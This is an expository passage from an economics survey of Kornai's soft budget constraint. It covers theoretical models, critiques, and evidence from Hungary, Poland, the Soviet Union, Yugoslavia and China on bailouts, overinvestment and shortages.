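Soft budget constraints also encourage gambles. A plant that is equally likely to return 170 or nothing has the same average return of 85, but the firm will accept it once *s* reaches 0.3. A firm that cares only about money will refuse a plant that is certain to return 85 unless rescue is also certain, because the plant offers no chance of a gain to offset the loss.

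So far the director has not valued growth for its own sake. Suppose he now values having a new plant at 5 million, whatever it earns, and otherwise treats the firm's money as his own. He accepts the original plant once *s* reaches 0.25, and the plant that is certain to lose 15 million once *s* reaches 0.67. With no prospect of rescue, he still turns both down, even though he values a new plant just as much.

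### Why limited liability is different

Limited liability also protects the owners of ordinary companies from some of their losses. If a company fails, its owner loses what she put in, but its creditors cannot take her house. Lenders bear the remaining losses, so they have a reason to refuse to fund the bad projects that this protection might otherwise encourage.

Suppose an owner puts 20 million into the original plant and her company borrows the other 80. If the lender asked for only 80 back, the owner would have an even chance of keeping 70, which is worth 35 on average and well above her stake. But the lender would get 80 after a success and only 20 after a failure, an average of 50. To break even, he has to ask for 140 after a success. The owner would then have an even chance of keeping 10, which is worth 5 on average, so she would expect to lose 15 of her 20. That is the whole of the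 plant's average loss, and she refuses to invest. In practice, most lenders would turn her down rather than quote an interest rate of 75%.

This changes if the lender expects a rescue. If he is sure that the state will repay him, he can ask for only 80 million in repayment, and the owner builds. Even a one-in-three chance of full repayment after a failure lets him ask for only 110 million, and the owner breaks even. The lender's expectation is enough to get a bad plant built, even when the owner expects to lose her own 20 million if it fails.

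Limited liability can still cause some overinvestment. After signing the loan, the owner may switch to a riskier plan, and a careless lender may not notice. But lenders are risking their own money, so they have reason to ask for collateral and restrict how the company uses the loan.

### How much a firm orders

Economists have also asked whether a soft budget constraint makes a firm buy more labour and materials than it otherwise would. Kornai and the Swedish economist Jörgen Weibull formally modelled this question in 1983, with a paternalistic state backing the firm. In *Budget constraints, bailouts, and the firm under central planning*, Goldfeld and Quandt (1988) modelled a centrally planned firm that may receive a bailout. They did not try to explain why soft budget constraints should have different effects in planned and market economies.

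The table shows the basic logic for a firm choosing the size of its plant. Demand is equally likely to be high or low, and the last three columns give the firm's expected gain at three levels of softness.

| Plant | Cost | Return if demand is high | Return if demand is low | Gain at *s* = 0 | Gain at *s* = 0.5 | Gain at *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 90 | 40 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 |
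| Medium | 100 | 165 | 50 | 7.5 | 20 | 32.5 |
| Large | 150 | 225 | 55 | −10 | 13.75 | 37.5 |

The firm builds the small plant if it expects no help, the medium one if it thinks rescue is as likely as not, and the large one if it is certain of rescue. The medium plant makes money on average, so an auditor who didn't compare it with the small plant would find nothing wrong. But it costs 50 more than the small plant and returns only 42.5 more on average. A soft budget constraint can therefore cause overinvestment by leading firms to make sound projects too big.

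Economists call this rise in demand for inputs the Kornai effect, and it depends on how the backer helps. *The Kornai effect and soft budget constraints* (1995) derives conditions for the effect when the subsidy rate is fixed, random, or random and partly dependent on what the firm does. The table shows why such conditions matter. If the state sends the firm the same cheque every year whatever it builds, the cheque adds the same amount to every row and the firm still chooses the small plant. The firm also chooses the small plant if the state covers losses of up to 30 but pays nothing when the loss is larger. If the state covers only losses above 60, because it fears the collapse of large firms but not small ones, the firm chooses the large plant.

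### From unlimited requests to shortages

In *Resource constrained versus demand constrained systems* (1979), Kornai explains that a firm's output can be limited by its physical resources, its buyers or its money. Suppose a shoe factory has the leather and workers for 900 pairs a day, enough money for 800, and buyers for 700. Under a hard budget constraint, it stops at 700. If it can pass its losses to a ministry, money no longer limits it. If its customers are shops and firms that can do the same, their orders may no longer limit it either, and it makes all 900 pairs. Kornai calls an economy resource-constrained if its firms typically run out of resources first, and demand-constrained if they typically run out of buyers first. He classifies the classical socialist economy as resource-constrained.

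Somebody other than the firm therefore has to limit its investment. If every director asks for a new plant, the ministry has to choose among their requests. Raising the interest rate won't help much, because directors who expect the state to cover the bill will promise to pay almost any rate. The ministry therefore rations funds by judging applications, and each director tries to make his own project look cheap.

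Suppose two firms want to build identical plants that will cost 100 million each. One director estimates the cost accurately, and the other estimates 60 million. The ministry approves the second plant because it appears cheaper. When the 60 million is gone, the director reports unforeseen difficulties and asks for the rest, and the ministry pays because a finished plant is worth more to it than an abandoned one. Under a hard budget constraint, he would have run out of money with the plant unfinished. Once construction has started, he switches from understating costs to asking for more each year than he needs, because he expects the ministry to trim his request.

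Low estimates also make the ministry approve too many projects. If it has 300 million to commit and every applicant estimates 60 million, it approves five plants that will cost 500 million in total. It then has to find another 200 million or build more slowly.

Building all the plants at once delays output even if the ministry eventually finishes them. Suppose it can spend 100 million a year on the five plants. If it builds them one after another, a plant opens every year and the average wait is three years. If it divides the money equally, each plant gets 20 million a year and all five open at the end of the fifth year. The total cost is the same, but no plant operates until then. Each director still prefers to start now, since he has a stronger claim to next year's money for a plant under construction than for one that is only planned.

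If the ministry approves more building than the country's supply of cement, steel and workers can support, some sites stand idle until deliveries arrive. Their managers respond by ordering materials early and stockpiling them, which leaves less for other sites and gives other managers a reason to do the same.

In the second half of his 1979 paper, Kornai describes the result for the whole economy with a hydraulic analogy, calling the pull of firms' demand "suction". The economy's spare materials and labour are like water in a tank. Households draw from it through a tap that closes when their wages run out, while firms with soft budget constraints have pumps that keep running. Adding water, for example by opening another steelworks, raises the level only until the pumps draw it down again. Kornai therefore held that such an economy permanently reproduces shortage and does not grow out of it.

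### Whether softness is enough to cause shortages

The argument that leads from a single losing plant to a national shortage is less secure at its last step, which Gomulka (1985) criticized in *Kornai's Soft Budget Constraint and the Shortage Phenomenon*. The central objection is that soft budget constraints do not produce shortage unless something also holds prices down. When buyers want more steel than there is, a seller who is free to raise the price can do so until some of them give up. Steel is then expensive, and there is possibly inflation, but anyone willing to pay can buy it.

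Kornai replied in *Gomulka on the Soft Budget Constraint* (1985), and he later claimed only that soft budget constraints may generate excess demand under certain conditions. One such condition is that buyers who expect rescue hardly cut their orders when the price of steel rises. If enough buyers behave this way, even a free price may not balance the market. Where many buyers pay with their own money, the objection is correct, and a full explanation of shortage must include why the state keeps prices low.

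*A Theory of Shortage in Socialist Economies* (Qian, 1994) models an economy in which firms use a consumer good as an input and the seller cannot tell firms from households. The state bank cannot commit itself to abandoning bad projects. A market-clearing price would therefore do harm, because too many bad projects would start and crowd out household consumption.

Suppose there are 100 tonnes of coal. Households want 60 tonnes at a price of 1 and only 10 at a price of 3, while firms with bad projects want 90 at either price because the bank will pay. At a price of 3, the market clears, with households getting 10 tonnes and the projects 90. At a price of 1, buyers want 150 tonnes, so there is a shortage. If everyone gets two-thirds of what they ask for, households receive 40 tonnes and the projects 60, so homes are warmer and fewer bad projects go ahead than at a price of 3. A planner who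 cannot stop the bank from refinancing the projects may prefer this outcome.

The argument partly reconciles Kornai with Gomulka. Low prices cause the shortage directly, which is consistent with Gomulka's objection, but soft budget constraints give planners a reason to keep prices low. Maskin cites Qian's model to help explain the pervasive shortages of the Soviet bloc. Low prices are a crude remedy because good projects also receive less coal than they need, and a household that would pay a great deal for more heat may get no more than one that hardly cares. The model also assumes that planners want to protect households. Another explanation is that officials keep goods scarce so that they can collect bribes from buyers. If every firm had a hard budget constraint, planners in Qian's model would lose their reason to keep prices low, but officials seeking bribes would not.

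### Planners who wanted growth anyway

A different objection is that firms' budgets hardly mattered, because the state itself wanted as much investment as possible. Bajt (1991), in *Irrelevance of the soft budget constraint for the shortage phenomenon*, attributes by far the largest part of excess demand to the state's preference for fast growth. In his view, planners were better at generating investment than at expanding production. Workers building a factory spend their wages right away, but the factory produces nothing until it opens, and perhaps less than planned after that. Demand therefore exceeds supply even if every firm has to cover its own costs.

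Bajt also disputes Kornai's explanation of firms' behaviour. He argues that Kornai implicitly assumes one price regime for firms that sell inputs and another for firms that buy them, which cannot be right because every firm does both. He attributes firms' seemingly boundless demand for materials to unreliable deliveries. A manager who expects to receive five-sixths of what he orders will order 120 tonnes to get 100. In his view, the underlying cause is inefficiency, as when workers and managers do less work than they contracted for without a matching cut in pay.

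His argument explains the total amount of investment better than it explains how firms behave within that total. If the government decides to devote a third of national income to building, that decision explains why the country builds so much, without any appeal to directors' ambition. But a high growth target does not explain why directors understate costs or ask for far more projects than the plan contains. Unreliable deliveries can explain large orders for steel, but not why a firm would want a plant that it expects to lose money. The two accounts can also overlap, since ministers and planners lead organizations too. If they share the expansion drive and answer to nobody for losses, their growth targets partly result from that drive.

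If Bajt is right, a government can end most of the excess demand by lowering its growth targets, even if it keeps rescuing firms. Kornai's account implies that firms will keep pressing for more projects after the targets fall, and the ministry will have to keep refusing them.

A more basic criticism comes from the Austrian school of economics, which stresses the knowledge that market prices carry. *János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism* treats soft budget constraints as a consequence of deeper problems with socialism, which stem from the limits on what people can know when they decide without markets. In the example above, the firm could compare a cost of 100 with returns of 150 or 20. But if officials set the prices of steel, labour and shoes, those figures are a poor guide to whether the plant is worth building. A loss may mean that managers wasted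 steel, or that an official priced shoes too low. A state that closed every loss-making firm at such prices would shut some useful ones and keep some wasteful ones. This criticism does not refute Kornai's account of why managers ask for so much, but it implies that enforcing budgets without freeing prices could fail to direct investment to better uses.

### Worthwhile projects that never start

A soft budget constraint can also prevent good investment. It did not affect good projects in the example of the 100-million plant because the backer there approved whatever the firm proposed. In the Dewatripont–Maskin model, a state that cannot refuse to refinance projects may prefer to fund none. A milder response is to screen proposals more strictly at the start.

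Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, apply this to research. Nobody can tell at the outset which new ideas will work, so a good system tries many and drops the failures. In the model, a backer that cannot commit to dropping failures does best by having a bureaucracy screen proposals in advance, though the bureaucracy rejects some promising projects and delays others. Their 1992 working paper, *Innovation and financial constraints centralised and decentralised economies*, described research as "too-early-to know" and its consequence in a centralized economy as "too-late-to stop".

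In a simplified example, a research project costs 1 for a first trial, 3 for development and 3 for completion. The finished project returns 20 if the idea is good, a net gain of 13, but only 4 if the idea is bad. The research team learns after the trial whether the idea is good, but the backer learns only after development.

Under a hard budget constraint, a team with a bad idea knows that the backer will cut it off after development. If the team gains nothing from an abandoned project, it stops after the trial, and the idea costs only 1. Under a soft budget constraint, the team says nothing and continues. By the time the backer finds out, spending another 3 will return 4, so the backer funds the project. In total, the bad idea costs 7 and returns 4, a loss of 3.

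A novel idea with a 10% chance of being good is worth 0.1 × 13 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.4 with hard budgets, so the backer should try it. With soft budgets it is worth 0.1 × 13 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.4, so the backer should refuse. Soft budgets raise the lowest acceptable chance of success from about 7% to about 19%.

Screening does the least harm where officials already know a lot. A committee can judge a slightly larger version of a familiar turbine quite well from the drawings, but it has little information for judging a new kind of engine. In Qian and Xu's model, the loss from soft budget constraints is greater the less officials know beforehand. The same state may therefore build too many steelworks and try too few new technologies.

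Maskin cites this work as a possible explanation for the Soviet Union's relatively poor record in developing new technology. A simpler, competing explanation is that Soviet managers had to meet output targets, and a new method that stopped the production line for a few months could cost them their bonus even if the state was willing to pay for the method.

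## Evidence from the planned economies of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union

Hungary is the natural place to test Kornai's account, since he developed it there and every state firm had to file a balance sheet. In *Softness of the Budget Constraint*, Kornai and Matits (1984) collected the balance sheets of all Hungarian state firms from 1975 to 1980 to find out whether a firm's profits and losses affected what happened to it. For 1980 alone, they had about 190,000 entries from 1,636 firms.

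### Profit before and after the state stepped in

Kornai and Ágnes Matits first calculated what each firm would have earned in a given year if the state had neither taxed nor helped it, which they called its original profit. They then subtracted taxes and added subsidies in stages until they reached the profit the firm actually had left. A 1982 finance ministry study had listed 228 separate measures that affected firms' profits. To compare large and small firms, Kornai and Matits divided each profit figure by the firm's total assets.

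In 1980 the state's taxes on these firms came to 128% of their combined original profit, and its subsidies to them came to 109%. The state therefore took more than the firms had earned and gave most of it back, though not to the same firms.

| All state firms, 1980 | Original profit | Profit in the balance sheet | Profit after all taxes and subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms making a loss | 24.0% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
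| Firms earning more than 30% on assets | 168 | 68 | 8 |

Almost a quarter of the firms lost money before the state intervened, and about three firms in the whole country did afterwards. The most profitable firms lost most of their advantage. In industry, profits mostly ranged from −15% to 27% of assets before the state intervened, and ranged from 0 to 12% afterwards.

A firm that earned more than another therefore had little reason to expect to end up with more. Across all state firms, the correlation between original and final profit was 0.22 in 1980, so differences in original profit accounted for only about 5% of the differences in final profit. In industry the correlation was practically zero. Agriculture was the exception, with a correlation of 0.73 even among state farms. Kornai and Matits suggest that state farms behaved more like the surrounding cooperatives and private plots, whose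 operators cared about profit.

They could not establish which firms were favoured beyond this general levelling. Other Hungarian economists thought that help went to large firms, to priority industries, to about fifty firms that the authorities had singled out in the early 1970s, or to directors with good connections. The accounts neither confirmed nor refuted any of these ideas, so they do little to show which motives explain the rescues.

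A weak link between original and final profit does not by itself prove that budget constraints were soft. Officials set many prices, and a subsidy may only have offset a low one. Suppose a bakery spends 10 on a loaf, must sell it for 8, and receives a fixed subsidy of 3. Its original profit is −2 and its final profit is 1. If waste raises its costs to 12, it loses 1 per loaf, and no one covers the loss. The bakery depends on the state to survive but still has a hard budget constraint. Kornai and Matits set this distinction aside because they wanted to measure the combined effect of all taxes and subsidies, whatever the reason for each.

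Their results are still hard to explain with fixed subsidies alone. With a fixed payment per loaf, some bakeries would waste flour or buy the wrong ovens and end the year with a loss. Only three of 1,636 firms did, so the state must have been adjusting its help to each firm's results. A better test would be to check whether a single firm's subsidy rose when its costs did.

### Losses, closures and new plants

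The study also applied Kornai's two 1979 tests, survival and growth. More than 20% of the firms had a negative original profit year after year. Over five years, the authorities closed or merged firms equal in number to 6.5% of those that operated throughout. Most of these firms were not loss-makers. In light industry, for example, the firms that disappeared after 1978 had earned 21.5% on their assets that year, against 8.8% for the firms that survived. The surviving firms were more profitable in only two of the industry comparisons.

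The state-owned firms that ceased to exist did so because officials ordered it, not because the firms had run out of money. Many were absorbed by other firms, and merging a profitable firm into a weak one is a way of rescuing the weak one. Firms faced very little financial discipline, and a count of closures would have overstated it.

To apply the growth test, Kornai and Matits divided each firm's investment spending by its assets and compared the result with its profits in earlier years. The table shows the correlations for profits earned in 1977.

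| Measure of 1977 profit | Investment in 1978 | Investment in 1979 | Investment in 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original profit | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Profit in the balance sheet | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Profit after all taxes and subsidies | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Firms that had earned more from their customers did not invest more. Industrial firms with the largest losses invested only slightly less two years later than profitable ones did. Kornai's theory predicts this pattern.

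The correlation of 0.30 in the last row of the table conflicts with Kornai and Matits's conclusion that none of the correlations differ significantly from zero. With about 1,600 firms, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.05. For some of these years, firms that the state left with more money later invested more. The correlation is modest, accounting for about 9% of the differences in investment, and it does not appear for profits earned in 1975.

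This has two possible explanations. Firms may have wanted to invest and spent whatever money they had left, in which case the state influenced their investment by deciding how much to leave them. Or the authorities may have decided which firms should expand and let them keep the money for it, so that the firms were carrying out the authorities' plan.

The 1968 reform had also promised workers a share of their firm's profits, to make them care about profitability. By 1980 these payments followed wages closely but had little relation to profits, and in several industries even workers at loss-making firms received them. Kornai and Matits had expected budget constraints to have hardened somewhat since the reform, and were surprised to see no sign of this. But they had no comparable figures from before 1968, so they could not measure any change directly.

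### Why the banks did not impose discipline

Kornai and Matits left bank credit out of their calculations. The state bank could have restrained investment by weak firms by refusing to lend to them, even while the treasury covered their losses. Asztalos, Bokros and Surányi explain why this did not happen in *Reform and Financial Institutional System in Hungary* (1984).

The bank had a legal claim on the property of firms that failed to repay. It could not enforce the claim and had no interest in doing so, since it could not run out of money inside Hungary and was insensitive to profit. Its departments were organized by branch of industry, so each was closer to the industry it lent to than to the bank's own business. No institution could wind up a bankrupt firm or transfer its assets to new managers. Overdue and rescheduled loans were growing by the early 1980s.

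Some firms had a good excuse for not repaying their loans. They had no way to raise permanent capital, so they borrowed for projects that could take more than ten years to pay back, during which the government might change the rules on prices and taxes. When a firm defaulted, nobody could say whether its managers had done badly or the loan terms had been impossible to meet from the start. Policy burdens make it similarly hard to tell whether managers are at fault.

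The bank also had little say over which projects went ahead. The national plan set quotas for lending to each sector, and some large projects received credit before the bank had compared them with other projects. After the 1968 reform, the centre still decided much of what firms built.

### Cycles of starting and stopping

Investment in planned economies rose and fell in waves, although these economies were supposed to be free of the booms and slumps of capitalism. *Investment cycles in planned economies* (1978), by the Hungarian economist Tamás Bauer, gives the best-known explanation. In Bauer's account, a wave begins when planners approve many new projects at once. Because applicants gave low cost estimates, spending rises far above the plan. Work slows on every site, and the country imports more than it can afford. The planners then stop approving new projects and freeze some that are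 under way. Once enough existing projects are finished, shortages ease and approvals start again. The waves usually peaked in the second or third year of a five-year plan.

Zou, in *A note on the Bauer-Kornai investment cycle theory*, reduces the cycle to two rules. Shortage gets worse when investment is above its normal level, and planners cut investment when shortage is above its normal level. If *I* is the share of national income invested, *Z* is the severity of shortage, and a star marks the normal level of each, the simplest version is

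d*Z*/d*t* = *a*(*I* − *I*\*) and d*I*/d*t* = −*b*(*Z* − *Z*\*),

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers. When investment has fallen back to normal, shortage is at its worst, so planners go on cutting. By the time shortage is back to normal, investment is at its lowest, and it starts to recover only as shortage falls further. Nothing in the two rules brings the cycle to an end.

These equations don't include firms or rescues. A government that reacted late to shortages could produce the whole cycle even if every firm had a hard budget constraint. The equations also take the normal level of investment as given, so they explain why investment fluctuated but not why it was so high on average.

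In an older theory, the Czech economist Josef Goldmann thought that large plants started in one boom stalled for eight to ten years, then opened together in the next boom and helped to drive it. Kyn, Schrettl and Slama (1979), in *Growth Cycles in Centrally Planned Economies*, tested this with Czechoslovak data from 1948 to 1972, a period with two major downswings, in 1953–54 and 1962–65. They estimated how long investment spending took to become finished buildings and machines.

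The lag between investment spending and project completion was shorter than Goldmann's theory requires. Between 44% and 56% of spending went into projects finished in the same year, and another 19–28% into projects finished the year after. The lag averaged slightly under one year for all investment and slightly over one year for buildings. Completions therefore peaked about a year after spending did, within the same boom.

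These figures measure the average wait from spending to completion, which is shorter than the full construction time. If a plant takes eight years to build and spending is the same each year, the average wait is four years. An average wait of one year would correspond to about two years of evenly spread construction. The estimate has a margin of error of about a year either way, and it combines giant steelworks with small jobs that take a few months. It is strong evidence against an eight-year echo, but a minority of large projects could still have been badly delayed. In the Soviet Union, late completion was so persistent that *Investment Mobilization and Capacity Completion in the Chinese and Soviet Economies* (Harrison, 1985) studies its causes with annual data going back to 1928.

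Kyn and colleagues also found that output fluctuated much more than the amounts of labour and capital in use. Factories and workers must therefore have been much less productive in some years than in others. This fits Bauer's description of an overloaded economy, where a factory has machines and staff but is waiting for steel that has gone to a building site.

### What the Soviet Union got for its investment

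Heavy investment is overinvestment only if it returns less than it costs. The Soviet Union invested a large share of its income for decades while its growth slowed, and economists disagree about why.

William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment in capital and education. They attributed the slowdown mainly to falling returns to capital, because they estimated that Soviet industry could not easily replace workers with machines. In the extreme case of a workshop with 100 workers who each need one lathe, going from 80 lathes to 100 raises output by a quarter, but going from 100 to 120 adds nothing. A country that keeps adding equipment after it runs out of spare workers gets less and less for its money.

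Easterly and Fischer pointed out that capital also grew faster than output in Japan and South Korea, so the pattern was not unique to socialism. Returns can also fall without overinvestment. If the amount new plants add each year falls from 12 to 8 for every 100 invested, growth will slow, but the plants may still be worth building. Investment is excessive if the plants add 4 a year and wear out after 20 years, because they then return 80 for every 100 spent.

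In *The Rise and Decline of the Soviet Economy* (2001), the economic historian Robert Allen argued that after about 1970 the state wasted enormous sums re-equipping old factories that it should have replaced and extracting oil and minerals in Siberia at ever higher cost. On this reading, the Soviet Union might have done much better by investing the same amount differently. Allen also gave soft budget constraints some credit for the rapid growth of the 1930s. Firms with output targets and no fear of losses hired people whom profit-seeking firms would have turned away, at a time when millions of rural workers had little to do.

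Soft budget constraints could help explain the investment in old factories. An existing factory, unlike one not yet built, has a director to plead for it, workers to protect and earlier spending to justify. Investment in Siberian oil and gas is harder to explain this way, because the national leadership wanted the fuel and would probably have paid for it even if oil-field managers had not expected to be bailed out after a loss.

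### The Katowice steelworks

Poland's largest project of the 1970s raises the same difficulty. Edward Gierek, who had run the Katowice region for the Communist Party, became the country's leader in December 1970 and set out to modernize its industry quickly with Western loans. Work on Huta Katowice, a vast steelworks near Katowice, began in 1972, and the plant made its first steel in December 1976. It depended on Soviet iron ore, so Poland also built a railway of nearly 400 kilometres to the Soviet border, which used the wider Soviet gauge and opened in 1979.

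Polish exports did not grow enough to repay the loans, and in 1981 the government had to ask its creditors to postpone repayment. The steelworks stayed open and remained state-owned through the end of communism. The state later merged it with other steel producers and sold the group to a private owner in the early 2000s.

Poland's leadership decided to build the steelworks without needing to be persuaded by an existing firm. Regional officials wanted the plant, but so did Gierek, so it is a poor example of a firm exploiting a reluctant ministry. The expectation of rescue had a clearer effect on lending to the Polish state. Many Western bankers assumed that the Soviet Union would cover its allies' debts, so they lent to Poland more freely than its own prospects justified. The Soviet Union did not take over the debt when Poland could not pay, but by then the loans had been made and the steelworks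 built.

### Firms' appetite or planners' choice

The Hungarian accounts show beyond reasonable doubt that the state routinely covered firms' losses and that firms did not need profits to invest. It is much less clear that total investment was so high because firms expected to be rescued. As Bajt objected, the leaders of these countries also wanted high investment, a preference that Bauer himself attributed to economic development, national defence and prestige. If planners order a steelworks and then cover its losses, rescue and heavy investment will occur together even if the firm's director never wanted the plant.

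Figures on completed investment cannot show whether firms or the centre drove overinvestment, because they record only what the centre approved. Applications would be more informative, especially those made during a freeze, when only firms that themselves wanted to invest would have kept asking for more than the plan allowed. The low estimates in Bauer's account suggest that the firms drove it, since nobody needs to understate the cost of a plant that the ministry has ordered. Hungarians called this practice "hooking on to the plan".

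*Socialist Investment Cycles*, the first English-language monograph on the subject, argues that planners could adjust investment without endangering targets that mattered more to them politically. A government that can cut investment whenever it needs to can resist its firms' demands, though it may still face constant pressure from them.

Economists could learn more by comparing Hungary's state farms with its state factories. Both had the same government and growth targets, but profits counted for far more on the farms. If soft budget constraints drive investment, investment should have followed profits on the farms but not in the factories. Kornai and Matits do not report this comparison. It would be imperfect because planners gave industry and agriculture different priorities, but it would come closer to isolating the effect of expected rescue than any national total can.

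Reforms that reduced planners' power over firms provide another test. In 1986 Kornai examined Hungary, Yugoslavia and China because their reforms had gone furthest, and found soft budget constraints in all three. But Hungary is an imperfect test, because planners still directed credit there after 1968.

Yugoslavia provides the best evidence from the region that firms and local politicians themselves wanted to invest heavily, because no central planner ordered most of the country's investment. Workers formally ran the firms, and after reforms in 1965 the federal government handed most investment finance to banks. Firms and local governments had founded these banks, and the firms that borrowed from them also had votes in running them. Investment remained high through the 1970s, and banks and local authorities kept supporting firms that lost money.

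Yugoslav firms also had a reason to borrow that did not depend on bailouts, because inflation was often higher than the interest rate on loans. Suppose a firm borrows 100 for a year at 10% while prices rise by 20%. It repays 110, which is worth only about 92 in the previous year's prices. If it spends the loan on a project that returns 95 in those same prices, the project loses 5, but the firm gains about 3 without a bailout. Separating the effect of cheap loans from that of expected bailouts would require comparing firms that could borrow on the same terms but had different chances of being bailed out.

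## Evidence from China's state-owned firms

State and private firms in China have competed in the same industries for decades, so economists can compare how they borrow, invest and earn. This comparison was hard to make in the planned economies, which had few private firms. Since 2015 some Chinese state firms have defaulted on their bonds, so economists can also test whether firms invest less when they become less confident of rescue.

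### How the state supports its firms

The state owns or controls China's largest banks. Ding, Guariglia and Knight (2012) explain in *Does China overinvest?* that these banks lend readily to state firms at below competitive rates, without monitoring them closely. Private firms pay high rates for rationed loans and rely heavily on informal lenders and their own profits. A cheap loan becomes a rescue when the bank renews it for a firm that cannot repay, and the authorities have required banks to keep unprofitable state firms in business.

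Governments also help firms directly. Many firms, including some private ones, are formally affiliated with a central, provincial or local government, which can get them better loan terms, lower taxes and exemptions from import tariffs. A government may also arrange a takeover. Zhang's *Rolling back "too big to fail"* describes how a local government saved the Jiangxi Radio Factory from bankruptcy in 1997 by inviting a Beijing software company to buy it. In 2008 the agency that oversees the central government's firms gave about $1.8 billion to five distressed electricity companies.

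A local government financing vehicle is a company that a city or province sets up to borrow on its behalf, mainly to build roads, utilities and housing. The debt stays off the government's books. The budget constraint can be soft at two levels, because the vehicle's managers may expect the city to cover its debts, and city officials may expect help from the central government.

The state rarely promises in writing to rescue a firm, so investors speak of an implicit guarantee. According to MacroPolo's *Guaranteed Government Bailouts*, investors widely believed that local governments would always bail out troubled firms, so they saw no need to charge for the risk of default.

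### Losses, cash and investment

Li and Liang (1998), in *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint*, compared explanations for soft budget constraints using data on several hundred state firms from 1980 to 1994. Among firms that lost money, non-production staff, investment with below-average returns, and excessive bonuses contributed significantly to the losses. Surplus staff are consistent with politicians paying firms to provide jobs. Low-return investment fits the Dewatripont–Maskin model, in which the backer refinances poor projects. Large bonuses suggest that managers and workers were taking money out of firms whose losses they expected someone else to cover.

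This evidence is indirect because it concerns the sources of losses, not what managers expected. Also, some investments will always earn less than the average without being overinvestment.

Kornai's growth test is whether a firm's expansion depends on its own finances. *Investment and the soft budget constraint in China*, by Chow, Song and Wong (2010), applied a version of it to data from 1997 to 2003. In their model, firms with more money of their own invest more, but a soft budget constraint weakens the link. They used the state's ownership share as a measure of softness and found that investment depended less on cash flow in firms where the state held a larger share.

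If cash flow falls by 10 million yuan, for example, a private firm might cut investment by 4 million and a state firm by only 1 million. The state firm may be counting on a rescue, or it may have a good relationship with its bank, borrow to get through a bad year and repay the loan later. State ownership tends to bring both advantages, so comparing state and private firms cannot establish which one explains the smaller cut.

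A more direct test of softness is whether support increases as an organization's finances get worse. Eggleston, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Soft Budget Constraints in China*, ran this test on 276 hospitals in Guangdong province, using data from 2002 and 2004. After controlling for size, ownership and other factors, they found that hospitals with lower net revenue were more likely to receive government support afterwards. The result may not apply to industrial firms, since a government might support hospitals with low net revenue because they treat many poor patients.

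### The gap in returns to capital

The best-known Chinese evidence is a 2007 study by David Dollar and Shang-Jin Wei that compares what state and private firms earn on their capital. They used a survey of 12,400 firms in 120 cities to estimate each firm's marginal return, or what one more yuan of capital would earn. Wei reported on VoxEU that state firms had the lowest marginal return of any ownership group. They estimated that directing investment to inefficient state firms cost about 5% of GDP.

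Ding and colleagues applied the same method to a much larger sample of 100,112 mining and manufacturing firms from 2000 to 2007. They calculated the average return by dividing a firm's value added, which is roughly its sales minus the materials and services it buys, by its fixed capital. For the marginal return, they subtracted wages from value added before dividing.

| Owner | Yearly investment, as a share of fixed capital | Average return to capital | Estimated marginal return |
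|---|---|---|---|
| State | 2.6% | 55.3% | 19.6% |
| Private | 9.9% | 101.1% | 47.6% |
| Foreign | 8.9% | 118.8% | 47.3% |

These returns look very high partly because taxes, interest and depreciation have not been subtracted. Comparing returns across types of owner is more informative than looking at their levels. After adjusting for differences in size, age, finances and industry, Ding and colleagues found that state firms' returns were still 11.8 percentage points lower than private firms' on one of the two measures.

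State-owned firms have remained less productive than private firms. Hsieh and Song (2015) found that the gap narrowed between 1999 and 2007, when the state was closing or selling most of its manufacturing firms. But in 2007 state-owned and privatized firms still produced about 40% less per unit of capital than private firms. Jurzyk and Ruane (2021), in *Resource Misallocation Among Listed Firms in China*, found that the productivity gap among companies listed on stock exchanges grew from 2002 to 2009 and was still sizeable in 2019.

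Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow published a larger and more widely cited figure in 2009. They estimated that Chinese manufacturing would be 30–50% more productive if capital and labour were spread across firms as efficiently as in the United States. Their estimate covers differences among all firms in an industry, including those between private firms, so it does not measure the productivity lost to state ownership alone.

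### What the gap can prove

A gap in marginal returns between two groups of firms means that moving capital to the group with higher returns would raise output, but it does not mean that either group overinvests. Suppose capital costs 7% a year, and one more plant would earn 9% in a state firm and 18% in a private one. The private plant is the better investment, but the state plant is still worth building. If the state plant would earn only 4%, building it would be overinvestment.

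State firms may earn lower marginal returns than private firms because they borrow at lower rates, so a gap in returns does not show that anyone expects a rescue. If state firms can borrow at 4% and private firms at 12%, each group will keep investing until its next project only just covers the interest. Their marginal returns will then differ by eight percentage points, even if every state firm repays in full. Borrowing costs seem to matter in China. Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that manufacturers with higher average returns also paid much more to borrow, a pattern absent in American data. In their model, removing the frictions in lending would raise productivity by 25 percentage points, but by less than 2 points if nothing else were distorting how firms use capital.

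The gap may also be partly due to measurement error. A state firm with a large, nearly idle old plant has a low average return even if its next project would earn a high one. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2017), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, warn that differences in measured average returns need not reflect true differences in marginal returns. When they corrected American data for measurement error, an apparent sharp decline in efficiency from 1978 to 2007 disappeared. Dollar and Wei's estimate of the marginal return has a similar weakness. If a ministry makes a firm keep surplus workers, their wages lower the measured return on its machines.

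Several studies find the same gap with different samples, so it is probably real. The gap is evidence that state firms use capital less productively, but it is weaker evidence that expected rescue is the reason.

### High returns overall, and private firms that overbuild

Other evidence casts doubt on whether China was overinvesting at all before 2008. In 2006 Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Yingyi Qian estimated that the return to capital in the whole economy had stayed at roughly 20% since 1998, despite a very high rate of investment. They attributed this to fast productivity growth and a shift towards industries that use more capital.

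The average return on investment can be high even when a good deal of the investment is wasted. According to figures from the European Chamber of Commerce in China, excess capacity in 2005 was 34% in steel, 46% in aluminium and 88% in shipping containers. Still, the national return would probably have been lower if most of China's investment had gone into bad projects.

State firms invested least in the table above, which also raises a problem for Kornai's theory. The theory concerns how much firms ask for, and a government that was shrinking its state sector could have refused many requests. But the figures do not show state firms expanding faster than other firms in those years. Returns also rose steadily in both state and private firms.

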